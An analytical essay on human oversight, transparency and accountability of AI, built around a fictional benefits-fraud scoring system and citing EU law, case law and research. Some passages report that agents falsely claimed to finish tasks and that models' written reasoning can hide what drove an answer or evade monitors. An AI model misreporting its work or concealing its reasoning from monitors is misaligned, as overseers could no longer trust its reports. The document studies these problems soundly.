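Self-control in this sense depends much more on working conditions than on willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. The caseworker, by contrast, has too much to do. If he has eighty files to get through in a seven-hour day, he can spend about five minutes on each, and by late afternoon he may skim files he meant to read carefully. Training may help him notice this sooner, but giving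 him fewer files would help more.

The caseworker's intentions can be wrong because he is prejudiced against some claimants, or because of how the agency has set up his job. He both uses the score and oversees it, and Sterz and colleagues warn that such a double role can create conflicts. If the agency judges him by how much money he recovers, he has a reason to approve doubtful checks. If he has to write a report only when he rejects a score, accepting it is easier. Having to justify decisions can make people more attentive, so the agency should not simply abolish the report. It could ask for a short explanation in both cases, but then it would have to give him more time per file.

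The four conditions are useful for finding out what is wrong with a particular arrangement, but less useful as a standard that an organisation can pass or fail. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because the answer varies with the context. The agency therefore cannot use the conditions to work out whether five minutes per file is enough. The conditions also apply to one overseer at a time. Every caseworker might meet all four and have good grounds for each check, while the agency still investigates one district far more often than the rest.

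### Oversight as the work of an organisation

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers problems of this kind. It came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to appoint and train people to do it, and often has to divide the work among several of them. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test is harder to meet than the four conditions, because a well-informed and well-meaning overseer may still fail to prevent harm.

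The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the benefit-fraud case, the task layer consists of the selection of claims, the scoring system, the people who use it or whom it affects, and the agency's rules for the work. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and procedures that monitor all of this and intervene in it. Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three kinds of oversight:

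- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, as when the caseworker rejects a fraud check.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many outputs over days or weeks and changes the system or the work around it. An analyst might discover that people who recently moved house get high scores but have rarely committed fraud, and ask the developer to retrain the system.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. The agency's data protection officer might find that the system uses health records it has no right to use, and have them removed.

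All these overseers go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass problems they cannot solve to someone else. A caseworker who keeps seeing high scores for people who have just moved can reject the checks one by one, but should also tell the analyst.

Gaube and colleagues break the cycle down further. Monitoring succeeds only if the signs of a problem are available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. They treat this as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. The overseer can let a wrong score stand or reject a correct one, and how much evidence the overseer demands depends partly on how serious each mistake seems. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action is feasible at the time. For example,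 retraining the system may be the right response to the house-moving problem, but it will not help in time for a claimant whose money is due on Friday.

The framework includes a template for organisations to record who watches what, how often, and what that person may do. Gaube and colleagues report testing it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it revealed that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials suggest that the template helps people spot gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm, which is the framework's own criterion of success.

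Some difficulties remain even when an organisation has assigned every role. People who rely on AI for a task get less practice at it, and may lose the expertise they need to oversee the system. To prevent this, the benefits agency would have to let its caseworkers keep selecting some claims themselves, which would use some of the time the system was meant to save. Gaube and colleagues also doubt that real-time oversight is feasible for systems in which several AI components interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

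### Why AI agents strain the definitions

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps with little supervision. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its scoring system with an agent and instructs it to find overpayments. The agent looks up a claimant's address history, writes to her for a payslip, compares the payslip with tax records, writes again about a discrepancy and books a home visit. The expert group's definition of human-in-the-loop refers to "every decision cycle", but it is not obvious what counts as a cycle here. If each step does, the caseworker will spend his day approving database queries, but if only the final report does, the claimant will have had two letters and a visit before any official has considered her case.

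Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, which the professor would never have wanted.

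They conclude that reactive oversight, in which people respond to what a system is doing or has done, reaches its limits with agents. If the professor approves every action, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she only reviews overall patterns from time to time, she discovers the harm after it has happened. A public body may have to accept the first drawback when people's income is at stake. A better argument from the same example is that even a professor who approved every refusal might miss the pattern, because each refusal looks reasonable on its own.

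### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose to add what they call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms for the agent before it starts work. They call these terms a "normative agenda", which typically has four parts. For the agency's fraud agent, it might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first if aims conflict | Find likely overpayments with as little burden on claimants as possible |
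| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may read benefit and tax records, but may not contact employers or stop payments |
| Considerations | Values and commitments that guide cases the rules do not settle | People who are ill need more time to reply |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand over to a person | A second letter to the same claimant within a month, or a sudden rise in enquiries in one district |

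The triggers connect the two kinds of oversight because they determine in advance when a caseworker must step in. Baum and colleagues regard anticipatory oversight as an addition to reactive oversight.

The agenda needs considerations as well as rules because nobody can list every case beforehand, and because a good reason in one case may be irrelevant in another. Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of meaningful human control, in which a system "tracks" a person's reasons if it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The reasons can be immediate, such as the need to brake now, or more distant, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every immediate reason and still drive in a way that defeats the plan. The agenda is supposed to make the more distant reasons explicit enough for an agent to follow.

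No first version of an agenda will be complete, so the person in charge specifies one, lets the agent run, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. During inspection, people often discover commitments they did not know they had to state. The professor may not realise that students should have priority until she sees how many of them the agent turned away. For this to work, the technology must be able to represent an agenda as reasons and not just as a flat list of rules, leave a record that people can compare with the agenda, and put revisions into effect reliably and promptly.

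Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, two of the four researchers behind the proposal, have elsewhere classed this kind of oversight as a variant of human-on-the-loop. In a way it returns to the 2019 definition, which already included decisions people make before a system operates. The main difference is that the developer largely controls the design cycle, whereas the deployer would write the agenda and revise it for as long as the agent is in use. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who directs one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it can cover institutions. The benefits agency would therefore still have to decide whose agenda it is and how the director, lawyers and caseworkers should resolve disagreements about it.

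The most serious objection is that anticipatory oversight may create an illusion of control. An agency with a written agenda, regular inspections and a file of dated revisions will look as if it controls its agent, whether or not it does. Baum and colleagues raise this objection and warn of "oversight theatre". They reply that an agenda of real reasons is recognisably different from a compliance form, and that reading an agent's actions as a whole is different from storing its logs. They add that the person in charge has to answer for the results even if all the paperwork is in order. But they concede that these features make the illusion easier to detect without preventing it.

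This is a large concession, because inspection depends on the same human attention that fails in real-time oversight. An official who approves eighty fraud checks without reading them can just as easily sign off a month of logs unread. But inspectors have no queue of claimants waiting for an answer, and a colleague can read the same records again. The records may also be unreliable. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make working agents fail, and some of the agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems do not appear to meet the three requirements, and that organisations should put off high-risk uses of AI agents until the systems do.

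## Transparency: traceability, explanation and disclosure

Both the people who oversee an AI system and the people it affects need information about it. The expert group's transparency requirement covers a system's data, its workings and the business model behind it. The requirement is divided into traceability, explainability and communication, and an organisation can do well on one of these while neglecting the others.

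### Who needs which information

Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a system produced an output. The group asked organisations to document the data sets and processes behind a system's decisions, including how they gathered and labelled the data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided. The aim is to find out why a decision was wrong and to prevent similar mistakes.

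Such records are most useful to auditors. To examine a fraud score from last March, an auditor needs the version of the model that the benefits agency used at the time, the claimant's data as of that day, the threshold, and the caseworker's response. If the developer has since retrained the model without keeping the old version, nobody can reproduce the score. The auditor also needs to know how staff labelled the past cases used to train the model. If they recorded every overpayment as fraud, including honest mistakes, the model may predict who makes mistakes on forms rather than who commits fraud. A claimant will rarely ask for a log, but the agency can't explain her score unless it can reconstruct it.

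The group used "explainability" to cover both the technical process and the human decisions around it. People whose lives are significantly affected by a system should be able to demand a timely explanation adapted to what they know. The group also wanted organisations to explain how far a system shapes their decisions, why they designed it as they did, and why they use it at all. The last of these is easy to overlook. For example, the agency might tell a claimant exactly why her score was high without ever explaining why it scores people on housing benefit but not companies that receive subsidies.

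Communication includes the right to know that one is dealing with an AI. The group said that AI systems should not present themselves as human, and that people should be able to choose a human instead where fundamental rights require it. The right to know depends on interaction, so it protects a claimant who writes to the agency's chatbot but fits poorly when a scoring system reads her form without interacting with her, although the score matters far more to her. The principle of explicability is wider because it calls for openness about what systems can do and what they are for.

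Communication also covers a system's accuracy and limits, which the caseworker needs to know. If 30 of every 100 high scores lead to a finding of fraud, most of the people in his queue have done nothing wrong.

| Part of the requirement | Claimant | Caseworker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records that let the agency reconstruct her score if she objects | The source and date of the data behind the score | Model versions, training data, thresholds and logs |
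| Explainability | The facts about her that raised the score, in plain words | Which items in the file to check | How the model weighs its inputs across all claims |
| Communication | Notice that software helped to select her | How often high scores turn out to be wrong | The stated purpose and limits, to compare with actual use |

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's rule that what people need to see depends on the right they want to use. Someone who wants her data corrected has to see the errors, and someone who suspects discrimination has to see which factors went into the decision.

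### Can people contest a decision without an explanation?

The expert group justified explicability partly by its use in disputes, writing that without such information "a decision cannot be duly contested". The argument seems to be that to contest a decision, a person has to say what is wrong with it, and she cannot do that unless someone has explained its basis to her.

The middle step is too strong. A claimant who doesn't know why the agency selected her can still send documents that prove she is entitled to the money, or object that the agency missed a deadline. An advice centre that doesn't know how the model works could collect several hundred cases and show that the agency singles out one district. Even if the agency picked claims by lottery and so had no reasons to give her, the claimant could still dispute what the investigators concluded.

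She does need an explanation to challenge the reasons themselves. Suppose the system has attributed her sister's job to her. Unless someone tells her that the score is based on undeclared work, she has to guess what the agency suspects and try to disprove every possibility. The group may have meant this by "duly". A business manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry more cautiously calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for exercising one's rights.

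Explanations are also useful to people who have not yet decided whether to object. BEUC cites the *Ligue des droits humains* ruling, in which the EU Court of Justice held that people should know enough to judge whether going to court is worthwhile. A claimant who learns that the agency found a job she had failed to declare may avoid a hopeless appeal.

An explanation is not sufficient. Suppose the agency writes to the claimant that her score was high because she changed address three times in a year. Even if this is true, the letter is of little use if it arrives after her rent was due or names no official who can call off the check. It also explains the score without justifying it. She may accept that the system counts changes of address and still deny that moving house is a good reason to suspect anyone. To win that argument, she needs a standard that the agency has to meet and someone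 with the power to apply it. An explanation of her own case also doesn't show her how the agency treats everyone else.

### What "to the extent possible" allows

The group asked that decisions be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they directly or indirectly affect. It accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For such "black box" systems, it suggested traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The group contrasted shopping recommendations with systems that assess whether a prisoner should get parole.

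These substitutes help the auditor much more than the claimant. If the agency tells her that independent experts have tested the system and it is usually right, she has some reason to trust it in general, but she learns nothing about her own case. The substitutes work best when they catch an error before it reaches her.

The word "possible" is also vague. It could refer to what computer science can do or to what the agency can afford. More importantly, the agency partly determines what is possible when it chooses a model. If it buys an opaque system and then tells claimants that it can't explain their scores, it is relying on a limit it created. The clause makes more sense as a question to ask before buying the system. The group's remark about serious consequences supports this reading, but the group did not say outright that an organisation should reject a high-stakes system because nobody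 can explain its decisions.

Agencies may also keep their criteria secret to prevent evasion, which is a separate issue from technical difficulty. If an agency announces that deposits above €2,000 raise the fraud score, many claimants will soon deposit €1,900 instead. This is a fair reason not to publish the exact criteria, but a weaker reason to refuse to tell a claimant, after a check, which facts in her file led to it.

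### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

The expert group assumed that organisations may have to trade off accuracy against explainability. The assumption is understandable, because a model that combines thousands of small decision trees can represent patterns that five written rules cannot.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. She defines an interpretable model as one that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. Rudin argued that such models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending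 and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A model with a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately.

Rudin also argued on theoretical grounds that accurate models can be simple. For many data sets, a large number of different models fit almost equally well, and the larger that number, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Interpretability can also improve accuracy, because analysts who understand a model notice and correct errors in the data. Rudin conceded that good interpretable models can be harder to build and need more expertise. She thought companies had little incentive to build them, since they can charge for a secret formula but not for three simple rules.

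Later work complicates the other half of her argument, that people understand simple models better. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured understanding in two real policy settings, for instance by asking people to predict a model's output or identify its most important input. They found that people could understand black-box models just as well as interpretable ones, and that extra information about a model sometimes confused them. The agency therefore can't assume that a claimant will understand a decision just because the rules fit on one page. The findings don't restore the case for the trade-off, however, since they give no reason to expect the opaque model to be more accurate.

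Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data and weaker for free text, speech and images. A points table could not summarise a claimant's handwritten letter, for example. But fraud scoring mostly uses tabular data such as income, household size and past payments. Rudin proposed that organisations that introduce a black-box model should at least report how accurate an interpretable one would be. If 1,000 checks uncovered 320 cases of fraud with the black-box model and 310 with a points table, the agency would have to justify giving up understandable reasons to catch ten more cases. Publishing the points table might make it easier to evade, but the agency could keep the exact weights confidential and still explain individual results.

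### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

Developers who keep an opaque model often add a second program to explain its outputs. Many of these programs build a simple model that imitates the opaque one, at least for cases similar to the one being explained, and present the simple model's reasons as the explanation. The simple model can closely match the opaque model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them.

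Suppose the agency's system flags everyone who lives in a hostel and nobody else. Of 1,000 past claims, 100 came from hostels, and 90 of those claimants had recently moved, compared with ten of the other 900. The explanation program doesn't use the hostel variable, perhaps because the developer left it out of the list of factors to report. It produces the rule "flag people who recently moved", which matches the system's output for 90 of the hostel residents and 890 of the others, or 98 per cent of all claims.

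A hostel resident then receives a letter that attributes her fraud check to a recent move. The explanation sounds reasonable because she did move. But the system would have flagged her even if she had lived at the same hostel for ten years. She may spend weeks collecting proof of her earlier addresses, when her real complaint is that the agency treats hostel residents as suspects.

An auditor could detect this by changing one item at a time and rerunning the actual system. If the score stays high without the move and drops when the hostel becomes an ordinary flat, the letter was wrong. Rudin argued more generally that an explanation matching the original model in every case would be equivalent to that model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

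Misleading explanations can also be deliberate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two popular explanation methods that feed a model many slightly altered inputs. They built a model that could tell real inputs from altered ones. It discriminated by race against real people but applied a harmless rule to many of the altered inputs, so the explanations often pointed to an innocent factor.

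### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Research from 2025 shows that these written steps can differ from the process that produced the answer, so they may not be the explanation the guidelines call for, even if they look like it to a reader.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model correctly added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

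In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

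Hints of this kind are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. This happened with 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. The low figure is encouraging, although the test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

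Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning reveals more when a task is hard enough that the model needs the reasoning to solve it. A model that could have answered at once may give reasons it did not use, whereas one that has to work through several steps in writing exposes more of what it is doing.

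The reasons a language model gives the benefits agency can therefore be useful as an argument, but they are weak evidence of what caused the recommendation. If the model recommends a fraud check because two payslips disagree, the caseworker can compare the payslips, but he cannot tell from the text whether the claimant's surname influenced the recommendation. The auditor could find out more by changing the surname on a few hundred files and comparing the results.

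### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The EU's highest court heard a case in which the explanation of an automated decision did not seem to match the decision itself. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said the company had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information indicated very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay.

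The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase by comparing the regulation's language versions. Some suggest that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important or easy to understand. The court concluded that these meanings complement each other. It also recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced.

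The court derived the content of the right from its purpose, much as the expert group had done. People have a right under the GDPR to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't fully use that right unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if they are complex. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so that the person understands which of her data the company used and how.

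An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice disagreed, finding that simply providing a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because few people could follow either. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

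In the benefit-fraud case, the agency might give such an explanation by telling the claimant that it would not have selected her claim if she had moved once instead of three times. She can understand this statement, and the agency can generate it by running the actual system, which avoids the problem with imitations. But dozens of such statements may be true of one claim, and the agency could choose the least embarrassing one. The hostel resident might hear that a higher declared income would have prevented the check, and never learn about the hostel rule.

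Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company cannot simply refuse access on this ground, but must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also partly protects against false explanations, since a judge may see material that the company would not show a customer, although CK herself must still trust much of what she is told.

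### Transparency duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 spreads the ideas in the 2019 requirement over several articles, which protect different people. *Article 13* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear and complete instructions. Where relevant, these instructions must describe how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs, which supports traceability. The article directly benefits the agency and its caseworker but gives the claimant herself nothing.

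Article 50 turns much of the communication requirement into law. Developers must ensure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be reasonably obvious, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition, among other things, as the European Commission explains. These rules do not cover a fraud score that the claimant never sees. She would rely instead on Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

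Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other laws may restrict it.

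According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. But it could matter more for a decision like the agency's. The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the agency will say that a caseworker decides. The Court of Justice has treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so a claimant could argue that the caseworker merely follows the score. She doesn't need to win that argument under Article 86, which also covers decisions in which a human uses the output.

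BEUC wants official guidelines to apply the reasoning of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to Article 86, and to encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked. It also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as ineffective human oversight or biased data, so that they can complain to the authorities. This seems realistic for oversight, since an explanation of the system's role could include how often caseworkers depart from the score, but biased data will rarely show up in an explanation of one decision.

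In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who must inform whom | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developers inform deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product safety law (Annex I) |
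| Article 26, notice of decisions | Deployers inform affected people | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 50 | Developers and deployers inform people who encounter certain AI systems or content | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for marking content from generative systems already on the market |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain decisions to affected people | 2 August 2026, with the uncertainty described below |

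The amending law did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies already. The law did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it has nothing to explain before then.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the AI Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits agency's system falls under Annex III and its design stays the same, claimants might have to wait until then for an explanation under the Act. In the meantime, they can rely on the GDPR, if they can show that the score effectively determines the decision, and on any duty to give reasons that their national administrative law imposes on public bodies.

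## Accountability: who must answer, to whom and with what consequence

A claimant who receives a full and accurate explanation of her fraud score still needs someone who must deal with her objection. Accountability, the last of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, addresses this need. According to the European Commission's summary, organisations should have mechanisms "to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes". The expert group divided the requirement into auditability, the minimisation and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress.

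### The four parts of the requirement

A system is auditable if someone can assess its algorithms, data and design processes. The group accepted both internal and external auditors, but held that systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent audits. Companies do not have to publish their business models or intellectual property to meet this requirement, since an auditor can examine them in confidence. The benefits agency could still fall short without noticing if its contract with the developer forbids outsiders to test the model, because an independent auditor could then read the agency's files but not rerun a score. The requirement is only that an audit be possible, so the agency may satisfy it for years without anyone ordering one.

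Under the second part, an organisation should be able to report on the decisions that led to an outcome and respond to the consequences. The group recommended impact assessments proportionate to the risk, and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. It also wanted protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and other groups that raise legitimate concerns, so that, for example, a caseworker who tells his union that the system singles out hostel residents does not lose his job. But the group did not say to whom an organisation should report harm, or how soon.

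Trade-offs arise when two requirements conflict. Suppose lowering the score threshold would lead to 500 more fraud checks a year, which would uncover 50 more cases of fraud but delay money for 450 innocent people. The group wanted the agency to acknowledge this trade-off openly, assess the risk to fundamental rights, write down its reasons and keep the decision under review. Whoever makes the decision must be accountable for how they made it.

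Redress should be adequate and accessible when a system has an unjust adverse impact, with particular attention to vulnerable people. For the claimant, redress could mean that the agency ends the check, pays what it owes her and covers her late-rent charge. ALTAI asks about "redress by design", which means that an organisation plans how to handle complaints and corrections before anything goes wrong. The guidelines leave open who decides whether an impact was unjust. If the agency alone decides, the claimant has to persuade the organisation that made the mistake.

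### Responsibility, liability and transparency

The group used "responsibility" and "accountability" side by side without defining either. The two words are close in other languages too. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* (roughly, responsibility) from *verantwoording* (roughly, accountability), but both words come from *antwoorden*, to answer.

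One mistake can show how responsibility, accountability, liability and transparency differ. Suppose an analyst at the benefits agency skips a routine check for duplicate records, and 200 claimants appear to have two incomes. The analyst is responsible for the error, whether or not anyone finds out. The agency's director is accountable for it if a parliamentary committee can summon her to explain it, even if she had never heard of the file. The agency is liable if the law requires it to compensate the claimants. It is transparent if it publishes a notice of the error on its website, even if it answers no questions and pays no compensation.

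The expert group's separate headings for transparency and accountability make sense because an organisation that has published everything may still not have to answer to anyone in particular.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

The political scientist Mark Bovens developed a narrower concept of accountability while studying whether the EU had too little of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

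*Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) explains that the actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a particular person or agency, or something less tangible, such as the general public or, for a devout Christian, God. The actor usually begins by giving information about tasks, results or procedures, and after a failure it often has to justify itself as well. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes similar steps and adds that the consequences can be positive. An audit office holds an agency to account whether it praises the agency's records or criticises them.

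The word "may" means that a forum does not have to punish anyone. But if its judgement could have no consequences, the actor can treat answering as a courtesy. Bovens also sorted forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. The benefits agency may have to answer to a parliamentary committee, a court and an audit office, while an association of claimants can question it in public but cannot overturn its decisions. Bovens doubted that such social accountability is full accountability when the group has no means of imposing consequences.

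The table applies this analysis to the four parts of the requirement.

| Part of the requirement | Actor | Forum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The organisation, by implication | Internal or external auditors | None named |
| Negative impacts | The organisation, by implication | None named, though outside groups may raise concerns | A response to the outcome, of no specified kind |
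| Trade-offs | The decision-maker | None named | Review and, if necessary, changes to the system; no use of the system in that form if no trade-off is acceptable |
| Redress | None named | "Accessible mechanisms" | Adequate redress for the affected person |

The actor is the clearest of the three elements. The group wrote under the principle of fairness that the entity accountable for a decision must be identifiable, but it did not say how to divide accountability between a developer and a deployer. If the system misreads a claimant's bank statement, the agency can blame the software and the developer can blame the agency's records.

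The forum is much weaker, because auditors can ask questions and reach a judgement, but under the guidelines they report only to the organisation that hired them. The group also suggested appointing a person in charge of AI ethics, or an ethics board, but acknowledged that neither can replace legal oversight. An internal board may question a director well, but it will find it harder to pass judgement on one who decides whether to renew its members' appointments.

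The guidelines include almost no consequences for those who cause harm, since redress repairs the victim's loss and may leave the people who caused it unaffected. In comments on the guidelines, AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* asked what the legal consequences of untrustworthy AI would be. A voluntary text could not have created any, but the group could have listed the existing courts, data protection authorities, ombudsmen and equality bodies, and asked organisations to tell affected people which of them to approach. This would not have made the guidelines less flexible.

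### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers see a difficulty that better forums would not solve, because with AI there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which dealt with machines that continue to learn while in use. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
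2. A learning machine changes its own rules in operation, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over such behaviour to be responsible for it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So when the behaviour causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close the gap.

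The second premise does not fit every AI system. The agency's fraud model stays the same between updates, so the developer can test it on thousands of claims before anyone relies on it. This testing narrows the gap but does not close it, because the model's rules may still be too complicated to read, and a claim unlike any in the tests may produce a surprising score.

A more important reply challenges the step from the second premise to the third, because people can often control a risk without controlling the particular event. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite. Similarly, if the agency's director knows that most fraud checks fall on innocent people, she is responsible for the policy even if she doesn't know their names. This reply works for errors that someone could have expected and measured, but Matthias's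 argument keeps some force when the failure is of a kind that careful developers had no reason to look for.

Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), disputed that the technology itself creates the responsibility gap. In her view, whether anyone is responsible for a machine's behaviour depends on the practices people set up around it, and they can refuse to use machines for which nobody will answer. Her argument is persuasive for organisations, which can assign duties in advance. But being assigned a duty is different from deserving blame, and Matthias was partly concerned with what people deserve.

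Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is really four gaps. People may lack someone to blame, someone who can explain what happened, an official who answers to the public, or engineers who feel obliged to prevent harm. A compensation fund would not help with any of these.

Under Bovens's definition, a gap in moral responsibility need not create a gap in accountability, as long as someone has settled beforehand who will answer. The gap therefore matters less for public bodies than it first appears to. A minister has to answer to parliament for officials she has never met, even when she can honestly say that she did not control what they did. In the same way, the director can owe the committee an explanation for a score that nobody could have predicted.

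John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a machine causes serious harm and nobody is to blame, people may still want to punish someone even after compensation has been paid, and may settle on a person who does not deserve it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over it, while the technology and the company behind it keep their reputations. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both focused on operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had shaped what the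 operators could understand.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Its developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Once the software detected an emergency, it was designed to delay braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and some months earlier it had cut its test crews from two people to one.

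Vasquez had been looking away from the road for much of the trip. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was the only person charged, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

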